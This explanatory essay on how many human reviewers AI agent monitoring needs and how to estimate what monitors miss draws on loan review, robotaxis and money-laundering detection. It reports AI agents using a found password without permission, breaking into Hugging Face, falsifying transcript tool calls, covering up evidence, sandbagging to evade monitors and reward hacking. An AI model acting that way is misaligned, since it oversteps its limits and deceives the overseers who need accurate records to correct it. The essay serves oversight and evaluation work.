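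At 20 minutes each, 50 transcripts a week take about 17 hours to review, a little over half of one reviewer's week. A long agent run could take far longer to understand. At two hours each, the same 50 would need between three and four reviewers. OpenAI's roughly 1,000 moderate alerts in five months are a similar caseload, at about 46 a week.

Neither number measures how much misconduct there was to find. If a pipeline ranks its flags and passes on the worst 50, the total depends on how much the researchers are willing to read, and a week with twice as many bad transcripts would still produce 50 cases. An outsider would also need to know how many flags the filters removed and how worrying the 51st transcript was.

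### Money-laundering alerts in Rwanda

Payment companies face the same problem when they look for money laundering among millions of small transfers. In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, Nahimana and Gaba (2026) calculate how many analysts different detection methods would require. They used 9.5 million simulated transactions, about 0.1% of which were laundering. They trained their models on the earlier transactions and tested them on the latest 1.43 million, which included about 1,700 cases of laundering.

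The staffing figures below are hypothetical and assume 5 million transactions a day, 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours per shift. Nahimana and Gaba apply these assumptions to the fixed rules and the strict cut-off. The last row extends the same calculation to their results for the riskiest 1% of transactions.

| Method | Laundering found | Alerts that are correct | Analysts needed each day |
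|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 31% | 0.3% | about 29,600 |
| Trained model, strict cut-off | 3.8% | 89% | 14 |
| Trained model, riskiest 1% | 13.9% | 1.7% | about 2,800 |

A team of 14 analysts is affordable, but the strict cut-off that keeps the team this small finds only 3.8% of the laundering. Finding 13.9% would take almost 200 times as many analysts. Nahimana and Gaba acknowledge that the cut-off finds little and expect tips, shared intelligence and audits to help with the rest.

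Even 14 analysts is probably too few for the workflow they propose, because that figure covers only alerts at about the level they call critical. Their "priority review" level, with about three alerts per 10,000 transactions, would add 1,500 alerts a day and, at 20 minutes each, require another 83 analysts. Elsewhere they refer to an hour of investigation per alert, which would triple the time.

An AI developer could choose a similarly strict cut-off and report that most of its flags were correct and its reviewers had no backlog, both of which would be true of this laundering detector. The developer would also have less outside help, because the police may tell a bank about a suspicious customer, while an agent's covert misconduct may leave no one able to complain.

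### Letting the agent's confidence decide

Another way to reduce the number of cases is to have people check only the work the agent is unsure about. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) tested this with 16 agent systems on 750 audits of past patient records. In a typical audit, the agent had to decide whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. It gave an answer and its confidence, and an oversight rule then determined which answers to accept and which to send to a clinician.

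GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate when they worked alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to qualify for a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5. With 10,000 audits a month and 20 minutes per review, GPT-5.4 would need about eleven reviewers and Sonnet 5 about eight.

So the number of people needed to supervise an agent depends on whether it tends to be less confident when it is wrong, as well as on its accuracy. The 76% target was also modest, since it allows almost a quarter of the audits to end in error. The method is designed for honest mistakes, and a deceptive agent could get around it by reporting high confidence.

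### Robotaxis that ask for help

Robotaxi companies already run large fleets with few people. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 vehicles per assistant, although some of the vehicles would have been parked or charging. The ratio is an estimate because Waymo keeps its own figure confidential.

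Waymo also gave over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy assistants working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or less than two minutes of one assistant's time per ride. They can manage this because they respond to questions from the vehicles rather than watch them drive. A vehicle sends a question when it meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle it might drive around, and the assistant usually deals with it in seconds. In most cases, the vehicle resolves the question itself before anyone answers.

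Answering such a question is much easier than reviewing conduct, because the vehicle has already picked out the moment that matters and shows the assistant the scene. Someone who reviews an agent's transcript may have to find the important step among hundreds and then work out why the agent took it. More importantly, a vehicle asks for help only when it detects a difficulty, so it sends no request when it is confident and wrong. A coding agent that asks before using a password it has found is like a robotaxi asking for advice, and one person might be able to answer many such agents. If an agent uses the password without asking, a reviewer has to find that step in the transcript, and the ratio of 43 to one does not show how many of those cases a person could review.

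Quick answers can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a case in which an assistant gave a Waymo vehicle incorrect information and the vehicle then passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. Waymo's vehicles are supposed to reject unsafe advice, but this one didn't.

The senator's office had asked seven companies how often their assistants step in, and all refused to say. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate the assistants' workload or tell whether 70 people are enough. Waymo says its vehicles now make fewer requests per mile. Motional, another robotaxi company, says unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, after software improvements. A smaller share doesn't show that the total fell, but it suggests that fixing a common cause can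 relieve reviewers of a whole class of cases.

### What happens to reviewers' attention

The calculations so far assume that reviewers work equally well all day and recognise every bad case they read. Experiments on attention give good reasons to doubt this.

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked servicemen to watch a pointer move around a dial in small steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. Reading transcripts is more varied than watching a dial, so reviewers might tire more slowly, but a day of nearly identical false alarms could have some of the same effect.

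People also tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In an experiment Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

This could change the case for the second filter described above. Without the filter, a reviewer who reads 18 cases a day sees a truly bad one about once every six working days. If people missed bad transcripts as often as Wolfe's volunteers missed tools, reviewers would recognise about 63 of the 90 correct flags. With the filter, bad cases are much more common among those they read, and they would recognise about 68 of the 81 correct flags that remain. The filter would increase the number of faults caught, even though it discards nine correct flags.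 Wolfe's volunteers spent seconds on each image, so the numbers may not apply to 20-minute reviews, but a company could measure the effect in its own team.

People can also trust a machine too much. In a 1993 flight simulation by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, volunteers flew by hand while an automatic system looked after the engines. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers noticed about a third of its failures. When it alternated between more and less reliable, they noticed about 80%. A monitor that usually gives sensible explanations could make its reviewers careless in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. One remedy is to show reviewers the transcript before the monitor's verdict, although each case would take longer.

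There is less evidence about people who supervise AI agents at work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who were experienced users of coding agents, 12 of whom used them daily. The researchers and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft. The developers supervised agents in four ways: setting limits in advance, planning the work with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result.

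The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some found the agents' code hard to review and took passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. This saves a great deal of time, but it would miss a case like the agent that restarted a database with a password it had found, because the test passed. A team that relies on such shortcuts may have no backlog and still miss serious faults. We can't tell from the study how common the shortcuts are, since it was small and recruited people through professional contacts. The developers were also checking their own agents, and full-time reviewers may behave differently.

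### Limits on load, and what they cost

A company can protect its reviewers' attention by limiting how much they read. It might fill only 80% of their available hours with cases, which would also keep waits short. The three reviewers in the first example would then take 864 cases a month instead of 1,080, and handling all 1,080 would require 25% more staff. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee agents, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them practice that preserves their skills, all of which takes time away from reviewing cases.

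Robotaxi and driverless trucking companies haven't settled on a common limit. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks at the trucking company Aurora. In letters published with it, May Mobility reports requiring a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, and Tesla reports that its assistants typically spend seven and a half hours in their seats, with two 15-minute breaks and half an hour for lunch. None of the letters gives a maximum number of requests per assistant or any evidence that one schedule keeps people more alert than another.

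A company that sets a limit also needs a plan for when the work exceeds it. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its assistants are and can respond by making fewer vehicles available, calling in more assistants or moving work to another centre. An AI company with a limit of 864 flags a month has similar options if the number rises from 864 to 1,296.

| Response | Effect on the queue | Cost |
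|---|---|---|
| Slow every agent by a third | Flags fall to 864 | A third of the fleet's work |
| Pause the 5% of agents that produce 40% of flags | Flags fall to about 780 | 5% of the fleet's work, perhaps the most valuable part |
| Add two reviewers | The limit rises to 1,440 | Two salaries and a delay for training |

Slowing the whole fleet is simple but gives up a lot of work. Pausing selected agents gives up much less, but only if most flags come from a few agents and the company can identify them. Pausing them could still be a mistake if they produce many flags only because the company monitors them more closely.

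Adding reviewers keeps the fleet running but takes time. Motional says its training programme lasts about 60 days. Even if the three existing reviewers worked every available hour in that time, they would fall 432 cases behind. A company with a fast-growing fleet would have to hire reviewers before the flags arrive.

The backlog also disappears if the company raises the monitor's threshold until it produces only 864 flags, or if reviewers spend 13 minutes on each case instead of 20. Both changes let faults go unnoticed, though they seem to have no downside. Overworked teams may gradually do both without anyone deciding to, so the company should record every change of threshold and the average time per case.

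Offline monitoring makes it especially easy to ignore that reviewers are overloaded. If nobody answers one of Aurora's trucks, it makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, so a shortage of assistants soon shows up as stopped trucks. An agent under offline monitoring keeps working however long its flags go unread. The company therefore has to limit new work itself when flags pile up, for example by holding back new high-risk tasks whenever a serious flag has waited more than a day.

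## How to measure what monitoring misses

Suppose a company's monitor and reviewers confirm nine bad transcripts in a month. The fleet may have produced ten bad transcripts, of which they caught 90%, or 900, of which they caught 1%. The company can't tell which from the confirmed count alone, because that count is the total number of bad transcripts multiplied by the share caught.

A falling count of flags is also hard to interpret. If flags halve after a new model arrives, the model may be behaving better, or it may just be writing less about what it is doing. The same doubt applies to any argument that a serious fault would have shown up by now. In thezvi's paraphrase, Anthropic's August Risk Report argues partly that automated monitoring would have revealed models that were badly out of control. thezvi replies that Anthropic was slow to discover the three break-ins.

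When a monitor reports few faults, there may be few to find, or the monitor may be missing them. To tell which, a company has to estimate the monitor's sensitivity, the share of real faults it detects. The company can have people read transcripts that the monitor passed, plant test cases with known answers, or compare the monitor's results with another source of reports.

### Reading what the monitor passed

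Suppose a fleet produces a million transcripts a month, and the company has confirmed that 200 of the transcripts its monitor flagged are bad. Reviewers then read 3,000 unflagged transcripts chosen at random and find three bad ones. The sample is 0.3% of the unflagged transcripts, so the company estimates that the monitor missed 1,000 bad transcripts and that its sensitivity is about 200/1,200, or 17%. The estimate is rough, because finding three bad transcripts is compatible with anything from about 200 to 2,900 misses.

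Even if all 3,000 transcripts in a sample were clean, there could still be up to 1,000 misses, by the rule of three. To show that the monitor catches at least 90% of faults, the company would have to rule out more than about 22 misses, which takes around 135,000 clean transcripts. At 20 minutes per transcript, that is a year's work for 31 reviewers. Random reading is therefore a good way to discover that a monitor misses a lot, but showing that it misses little takes far more work.

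The method also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they read. If they recognise only 70%, finding three faults implies about 1,430 missed faults instead of 1,000.

The assumption that the transcript is complete and true is harder to check. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed contained tool calls that agents had falsified. This was an extreme test run, and ordinary records are probably much more reliable. But METR now argues that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems have started to cover up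 evidence.

### Planting cases with known answers

A planted test case is a transcript that the company has deliberately made bad. Airports test screeners the same way, with software that adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener notices. Real faults are rare, but the company can make as many planted cases as it needs.

Suppose the company plants 200 cases in traffic that the monitor reads in full. The company should follow each case through every stage until a person decides what to do about it.

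| Stage | Cases left | Share of planted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Company plants the case | 200 | 100% |
| Monitor flags it | 170 | 85% |
| Filter keeps the flag | 120 | 60% |
| Reviewer judges it bad | 90 | 45% |

The company could truthfully report that its monitor catches 85% of test cases, although only 45% lead to any action. If real faults behave like the planted ones, 200 confirmed real cases imply about 444 faults, of which the pipeline missed about 244. The breakdown also helps the company decide what to fix. The filter loses 50 test cases, more than the monitor or the reviewers, and improving the monitor would not recover them. If the company sampled only 25% of traffic, the share of cases that lead to action would fall to about 11%.

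Anthropic's published tests concentrate on the early stages. It has reported catch rates above 80% for its internal monitoring, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that the company hasn't extensively tested the summarising and human-review stages. Anthropic also sometimes changes its filters without measuring how many bad cases the new version loses.

Anthropic has run a similar exercise on its monitoring of training. The monitor reliably detected about 90% of known reward hacks, which are tricks that earn a model a high score without doing the task properly. In a harder version, which Anthropic considers unrealistically adversarial, about 40% of the hacks fell below the severity threshold. Three days after publishing its Alignment Risk Update in April, Anthropic amended it to clarify that its red-teaming had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system.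 Readers can easily mistake results like these for an assessment of the whole pipeline.

Planted cases are informative only if they resemble real ones, and a company can plant only the faults it has thought of. Small differences in how it builds them may also skew the results. METR found that monitors' average catch rate rose from 52% to 80% when they could read the agent's reasoning. If test writers make the agent's reasoning more candid than a real offender's, the measured catch rate will be too high.

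The results also go out of date. OpenAI's newer model Astra is better than GPT-5.6 at controlling its written reasoning, so a catch rate measured on the older model's transcripts may not hold for Astra. A company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the monitor or a filter.

Reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted, or they will read those more carefully. Someone else has to keep a list, to remove the planted cases from the statistics and to stop staff from launching a real incident response to one. Planting cases regularly may also make reviewers more attentive, since people tend to overlook things they rarely see.

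### Comparing two sources of reports

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by catching some, marking them, putting them back and then making a second catch. If they mark 200 fish and half of the second catch is marked, then about half of all the fish in the pond are marked, so the pond contains about 400 fish. This method is called capture-recapture, and using it to estimate what monitoring misses requires no test cases and no reading of unflagged transcripts.

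In a fleet, the monitor's flags are the first catch and reports from staff are the second. Let *n*₁ be the number of bad cases the monitor flags, *n*₂ the number that staff report, and *m* the number in both groups. The monitor flagged a share *m*/*n*₂ of the cases that staff found. If it does equally well on all the others, *m*/*n*₂ is its sensitivity, and the total number of bad cases is

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

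Suppose the monitor flags 200 cases and staff report 20, including 10 that the monitor also flagged. The estimated total is 200 × 20/10, or 400 cases, including 190 that neither found. If the monitor had flagged all 20, the estimated total would be 200 × 20/20, or 200 cases, with none missed.

Twenty reports are too few to support a claim of no misses, even if there are no other problems. A monitor with a sensitivity of 86% has about a 5% chance of flagging all 20, and it would have missed about 33 cases.

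A bigger problem is that the formula requires the two sources to be independent, and they aren't if staff notice only obvious cases. Here is a fleet that gives the same three numbers.

| | Obvious faults | Subtle faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual faults | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Monitor flags | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Staff report | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| In both groups | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The estimate is still 200 faults with none missed, but the monitor has missed 800. Staff reported only obvious faults. The monitor catches all of these, but it catches only one in nine subtle faults, which the staff reports don't measure.

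More generally, let *a* be the monitor's chance of catching a particular fault and *b* the chance that staff report it. With plenty of data, the estimate approaches *N* × mean(*a*) × mean(*b*)/mean(*ab*). It is too low if the faults that staff notice tend to be ones the monitor is also likely to catch. It can be too high if most staff reports come from systems that the monitor doesn't cover, because *m* will be small and the monitor will look worse than it is on the traffic it reads.

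OpenAI said its monitor flagged everything employees reported, which means that *m* equals *n*₂. The formula then estimates that the monitor missed nothing, whether employees reported three cases or 3,000. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour, and there are good reasons to think they do. The engineer in the opening example saw only that the test passed, so had no reason to report the agent's use of a password. OpenAI has also said that its monitor outperforms employee reports, so employees miss some of what the monitor finds. Nobody can tell from this how much misbehaviour both the monitor and employees miss.

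The result has some value, because a monitor that missed obvious cases would be useless. But it concerns OpenAI's internal coding traffic and doesn't apply to systems where the monitor isn't running. OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning weren't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

A better second source would draw on evidence from outside the transcripts. A firewall log records an internet connection regardless of how the agent describes it, and a database keeps its own record of who logged in. Rep. Casar's office has pressed Anthropic about this kind of evidence, and I think it is right to ask any developer for it.

 

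### Using several monitors

A company that doubts its monitor can add another. If two monitors each catch 80% of faults and their misses are independent, only 4% of faults get past both. In practice, monitors often miss the same faults. Suppose there are 1,000 faults, each monitor catches 800, and both catch 720 of the same ones. Together they catch 880 and miss 120, three times the 40 that independent monitors would miss.

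Capture-recapture would underestimate how many faults both monitors miss. Suppose each monitor catches 800 faults, including 720 that both catch, and 120 others escape both. The method would estimate a total of 800 × 800/720, or about 889 faults. Since the monitors catch 880 between them, that estimate implies only about nine misses instead of 120.

Monitors tend to make the same errors because they have a lot in common. For example, both monitors that rud.is lists at Anthropic are Claude Opus models. Monitors from different companies would share fewer weaknesses, but a missing or falsified step in a transcript would still mislead every monitor that reads it. They may also all rely on the agent's written reasoning. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra, when prompted to, could deliberately underperform in ways that evaded even monitors designed to detect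 this.

A second monitor that reads only what the first has flagged can remove false alarms but can't catch what the first one missed. To catch those misses, it has to read traffic that the first one passed, and it will add false alarms of its own.

How often two monitors agree is a poor guide to what they miss, since two that pass everything agree 100% of the time and catch nothing. Jarmak gives an example in which two graders both pass 85 items out of 100, both fail five and disagree on ten. They agree 90% of the time, but since each passes 90 items, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. A standard measure called kappa corrects for chance agreement. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

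Running two monitors on the same planted cases and counting the cases both miss can show whether they share a blind spot. If each monitor misses 20 out of 100 cases and their errors are independent, both should miss about four of the same cases. Twelve shared misses would suggest a shared blind spot.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance, assessed in 2026 what developers publish about offline monitoring of their internal agents. It knew of only two that had published anything, OpenAI and Anthropic, and concluded that outsiders can't judge how effective either company's monitoring is overall. Both companies use planted cases, which GovAI calls synthetic attacks. Anthropic's published results cover only whether the monitor flags a case, although later filters can discard cases it flagged.

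GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment;
2. report what fraction of synthetic attacks the pipeline sends to human review;
3. report what fraction of those the reviewers escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks they are meant to represent.

An outsider could multiply the three fractions to estimate what share of attacks the whole pipeline catches. If a company monitors 90% of outputs, sends 60% of synthetic attacks to review and escalates 75% of those, it catches about 41%. This assumes that attacks are as common in monitored traffic as elsewhere. An agent that knew which outputs were unmonitored could attack only in those, and the pipeline would catch none of its attacks.

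Anthropic's published sampling rates and OpenAI's coverage figure for coding agents partly meet the first recommendation. Time to detection can mislead because it excludes attacks that nobody detects. A company could report a median of 20 minutes while missing half of its synthetic attacks, so readers also need to know the share missed.

Realism is the hardest of the five to verify from outside. A company could get excellent results by using easy test cases, and it has good reason not to publish the cases, since future models might learn from them. An independent reviewer would have to examine them in private.

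### Outside evaluators

Developers have usually let outsiders test a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on the controls around a model, including whether the company's monitors cover all deployments. A tester who sees only the model can't check the monitors' coverage.

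In an early test, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities (METR, 2026). Some have since been patched, and none severely undermined the major claims in Anthropic's risk report. A similar three-week test at OpenAI, which METR carried out with Redwood Research and published in October, also found new vulnerabilities. Tests like these prove that certain misses are possible, but they don't measure how often those misses happen.

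In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

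The arrangement with METR looks more independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

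METR's work could produce the first independent figures on what Anthropic's monitors miss in internal use. It probably won't produce them for customers' use, because METR is still not allowed to see customer data.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but judges that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz hopes that OpenAI will treat this first phase as a step towards keeping the full promise.

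Evaluators will need more than access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It also says evaluators should examine whether flags reach the right reviewers in time, a stage that METR's account of its test at Anthropic doesn't mention.

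The Hugging Face investigation shows how much time and money such work can take. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, and spent about $400,000 on AI-assisted analysis. AI agents did much of the reading and were often unreliable, so outside evaluators also need planted cases to find out what their own agents miss.

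## How banks monitor portfolios of loans

Borrowers repay bank loans over years, and in that time a sound borrower can lose its customers, take on other debts or run out of cash. Large banks have thousands of business loans and millions of car loans and credit cards outstanding at once. They monitor the biggest business loans individually and small consumer loans in groups. A separate team checks the judgments of the staff who made the loans.

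### One loan from approval to repayment

Suppose a furniture maker borrows $2 million for five years and must pay $500,000 a year in interest and principal. Before the bank approves the loan, a loan officer studies the firm's accounts and grades the loan based on how likely the firm is to default and how much the bank would then lose. Each bank has its own grading scale. US bank regulators use the five categories below, and banks record how their own grades translate into them.

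| Category | Meaning | The furniture maker |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Nothing threatens repayment | It earns $800,000 a year |
| Special mention | A potential weakness deserves close attention | Its largest customer leaves |
| Substandard | A well-defined weakness puts repayment at risk | It earns less than the $500,000 it owes each year |
| Doubtful | Full repayment is very unlikely | It closes its factory and stops paying |
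| Loss | The bank can't expect to collect anything worth counting | The bank has sold the machinery and still has a debt on its books |

The contract also contains covenants, which are promises whose breach lets the bank act before the borrower misses a payment. One covenant might require the firm to earn at least 1.25 times its yearly loan payments, or $625,000. The ratio of earnings to payments is 1.6 at approval. When the largest customer leaves in the second year, earnings fall to $550,000 and the ratio falls to 1.1, which breaks the covenant even though the firm has paid every instalment on time.

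The bank could now demand all its money back, though that might bankrupt the firm. It is more likely to overlook the breach in return for, say, a higher interest rate or a claim on the firm's warehouse. It may also do nothing. *Benign Neglect of Covenant Violations* finds that banks with more capital intervene less after a breach and that their borrowers perform better. Those banks may have had stronger borrowers to begin with, so this is weak evidence that leniency helps.

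A bank can learn that something is wrong at a firm before the yearly accounts arrive. The firm might draw its credit line to the limit, send its figures late or fall a few days behind on a payment. In the European Union, the European Banking Authority (EBA) expects banks to look for such early-warning signs. *JevRisk* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EBA's list includes payments between 5 and 30 days late. Bad news about the economy also counts, so a bank can turn its attention to a loan before the borrower has done anything unusual.

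A warning sign may put a loan on a watch list, which managers follow more closely than other loans. According to the Open Risk Manual's *Early Warning Indicators for Credit Risk*, an online reference, the bank should also decide in advance what measures a warning will trigger. The head of risk management, the heads of lending and the bank's top management receive regular reports on the watch list. This makes it harder for a loan officer to withhold bad news about a client.

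If the furniture maker keeps getting worse, the bank may hand the loan to a workout group, whose staff specialise in troubled borrowers. They might agree to smaller payments over eight years or have the firm sell a building. If the firm finds new customers, its grade goes up and the loan leaves the watch list. Otherwise the bank sells the firm's collateral and writes off the rest of the loan.

### How often banks review, and how closely

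The main US text on monitoring loan portfolios is the *Interagency Guidance on Credit Risk Review Systems*, which the Federal Reserve and three other US agencies issued jointly in May 2020. The agencies expect banks to review significant loans, or groups of loans, about once a year, at renewal, or more often when there are signs that credit quality may be getting worse. A bank might therefore review a sound $20 million borrower every year and a similar borrower on its watch list every quarter. The interval formulas given earlier are based on the same trade-off between the cost of a review and the harm of discovering a problem late.

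Loan size matters because a review costs roughly the same for a large loan as for a small one. If a review takes a day of someone's time and costs $800, that is 0.04% of the furniture maker's $2 million loan but 4% of a $20,000 car loan, perhaps more than the bank earns on the car loan in a year.

In a full review, the reviewer checks whether the borrower is paying, where the money for repayment will come from, whether the guarantors could pay, and whether the borrower has kept its covenants. The reviewer also checks that the right people approved the loan and that the bank properly registered its claim on the collateral, because a faulty registration may put other creditors' claims ahead of the bank's. Finally, the reviewer judges whether the loan officer gave the loan the right grade and noticed problems in time.

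Banks group small consumer loans with similar risks into pools, such as all car loans to people with low credit scores, and monitor each pool mainly through payment data. Suppose 3,000 loans in a pool become 30 days late each month. Usually 30% of them, or 900, go on to be 60 days late, and the bank eventually loses money on half of those. If the 30% rises to 40%, the bank can expect 600 losses from that month's late payers instead of 450. It knows this well before it has to write off any of those loans, and without anyone reading individual loan files.

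Payment data can't show why the pool got worse, so banks also look at how they made the loans. The US agencies expect reviewers to examine automated approval and credit scoring where the bank uses them, including how often staff override the score. If most of the new late payers are people whom staff approved despite a failing score, the bank knows to change how it handles overrides.

The EBA's *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* (2020) set out European expectations in more detail than the US guidance. Most respondents to the consultation complained that the draft was too prescriptive for banks to adapt to their size. The monitoring rules apply to every loan, regardless of when it was made, and the EBA gave banks until June 2024, three years after the guidelines took effect, to adjust their monitoring systems.

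### Checking the loan officers

The loan officer usually grades the loan and, because they talk to the borrower often, is usually the first to warn of trouble. But the officer may have recommended the loan, may like the borrower and may earn a bonus that depends on the loan. The US agencies therefore warn banks against relying too heavily on loan officers and expect banks to have a loan review function, in which people who had no part in approving a loan and have no control over it examine it again and check its grade.

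A large bank may have a whole department for loan review. A small one can use outside directors, or loan officers who check one another's loans, as long as their pay doesn't depend on the grades they assign. The agencies consider it prudent for loan review to report directly to the board of directors, because the executives who would otherwise receive its findings may also be responsible for the lending. A bank can hire an outside firm to do the work, but the board remains responsible for it. Internal audit is separate and must be free to audit the loan reviewers.

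A review team can't re-examine every loan, so it draws a sample. According to the agencies, a risk-based sample typically includes all loans above a set size and enough smaller and newer loans to represent the rest. It also includes loans that staff approved as exceptions to the bank's policy, loans to the bank's own insiders, and loans in any fast-growing part of the portfolio. Rapid growth can make a portfolio look healthier than it is, because new loans have had little time to go wrong. The sample also includes renewed and restructured loans, because a bank can hide a borrower's inability to repay by lending it the money to make its payments.

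The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has a handbook for its examiners called *Sampling Methodologies*. It distinguishes judgmental (targeted) samples from statistical (random) ones. A statistical sample can give every loan the same chance of selection, or it can give every dollar the same chance. If it selects one dollar out of every $10 million and includes the loan that dollar belongs to, it always includes loans of $10 million or more and has a 1% chance of including any particular loan of $100,000.

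The US guidance sets no minimum for the share of the portfolio that loan review should cover. Each bank has to choose a share that fits its size and risks, considering what similar banks do. As with any coverage figure, the share depends on the unit, which here could be loans or dollars. Suppose a bank has 1,000 business loans worth $1 billion, and the 50 largest total $600 million. If its reviewers read those 50 and a random 95 of the other 950, they cover about 64% of the money but 14.5% of the loans.

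With this stratified sample, the bank has checked all of its large loans directly. If the reviewers lower the grades of 6 of the 95 small loans they sampled, the bank can estimate that about 60 of all 950 small loans have grades that are too high, although the true number could be anywhere from about 20 to 125. Which grades were wrong also matters. Lowering a loan from one good grade to the next changes little, but lowering it from pass to substandard means that the loan officer missed a serious weakness.

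Loan officers often disagree when a reviewer gives a loan a lower grade than they did. The agencies want banks to settle such disputes by a procedure agreed in advance. Typically the lower grade stands unless someone produces new information that persuades the reviewer, or an independent arbiter, to accept the higher one, so the officer can't keep a bad loan looking good by prolonging the argument. Problems not solved by their deadline go to senior management and the board. The board also typically gets a report on the review results every quarter.

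This rule errs on the side of caution, but when a grade falls, the bank may have to set aside more money for losses and may lend the borrower less. *The Impact of Bank Supervision on Corporate Credit* (Ivanov and Wang, 2019) studies a stronger form of outside checking, in which federal examiners review large loans that several banks share. It uses the way the agencies assign examiners to compare loans that received more scrutiny with loans that received less. More scrutiny led the bank in charge of a loan to monitor it more, but banks also lent less and charged more. Small borrowers that couldn't get money elsewhere suffered most. A bank's own reviewers may have a smaller effect on both monitoring and lending than government examiners do.

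### Why savers leave the monitoring to a bank

The economist Douglas Diamond asked in 1984 why savers lend through a bank at all when they could lend to firms directly. Suppose *m* savers together finance one loan, and it costs *K* to find out how the borrower is really doing. If every saver checks separately, they spend *mK*. If none of them checks, the borrower can claim to have earned nothing. They can share one check by delegating it to a bank, which costs *K* plus a delegation cost *D*, the cost of making sure that the bank does the work and hands over the money. Delegation is cheaper than separate checks when

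*K* + *D* < *mK*.

With 1,000 savers and a $1,000 check, separate monitoring costs $1 million and delegated monitoring costs $1,000 plus *D*.

The savers can't see what the bank collects either, so the bank could lie to them just as the borrower could. Diamond's solution is a debt contract, much like a bank deposit. The bank promises a fixed amount and suffers a penalty, such as losing its reputation, if it pays less. It keeps anything above the fixed amount, which gives it a reason to monitor. The savers only need to check whether they have received their money.

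The penalty is wasteful when it falls on an honest bank with bad luck, and *D* is the expected cost of that. Diversification reduces *D*. Suppose each $1 million loan repays $1.1 million with a probability of 95% and $500,000 otherwise, and the bank has promised its savers $1.03 million per loan. A bank with one loan breaks its promise 5% of the time. A bank with 100 loans breaks its promise only if at least 12 fail, which has a probability of about 0.4% if the loans fail independently. As the number of loans grows, *D* per loan approaches zero.

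This argument depends mostly on the loans being independent. If a recession makes all 100 loans fail together, the bank is back at 5%, and its savers can't tell from the shortfall whether it neglected its borrowers. This is one reason regulators care about concentration and the US agencies want reviewers to look at loans whose repayment depends on a common factor, such as the price of oil.

Diamond's model treats a bank as one person, but real banks delegate the monitoring again, to loan officers. In 1989, Gregory Udell treated loan review as a way for management to control officers whose effort it can't observe directly. An officer who has neglected a client can leave the loan's old grade in place for a year or two, and management will see only that the client is still paying. A reviewer who opens the file may discover the neglect before the client defaults.

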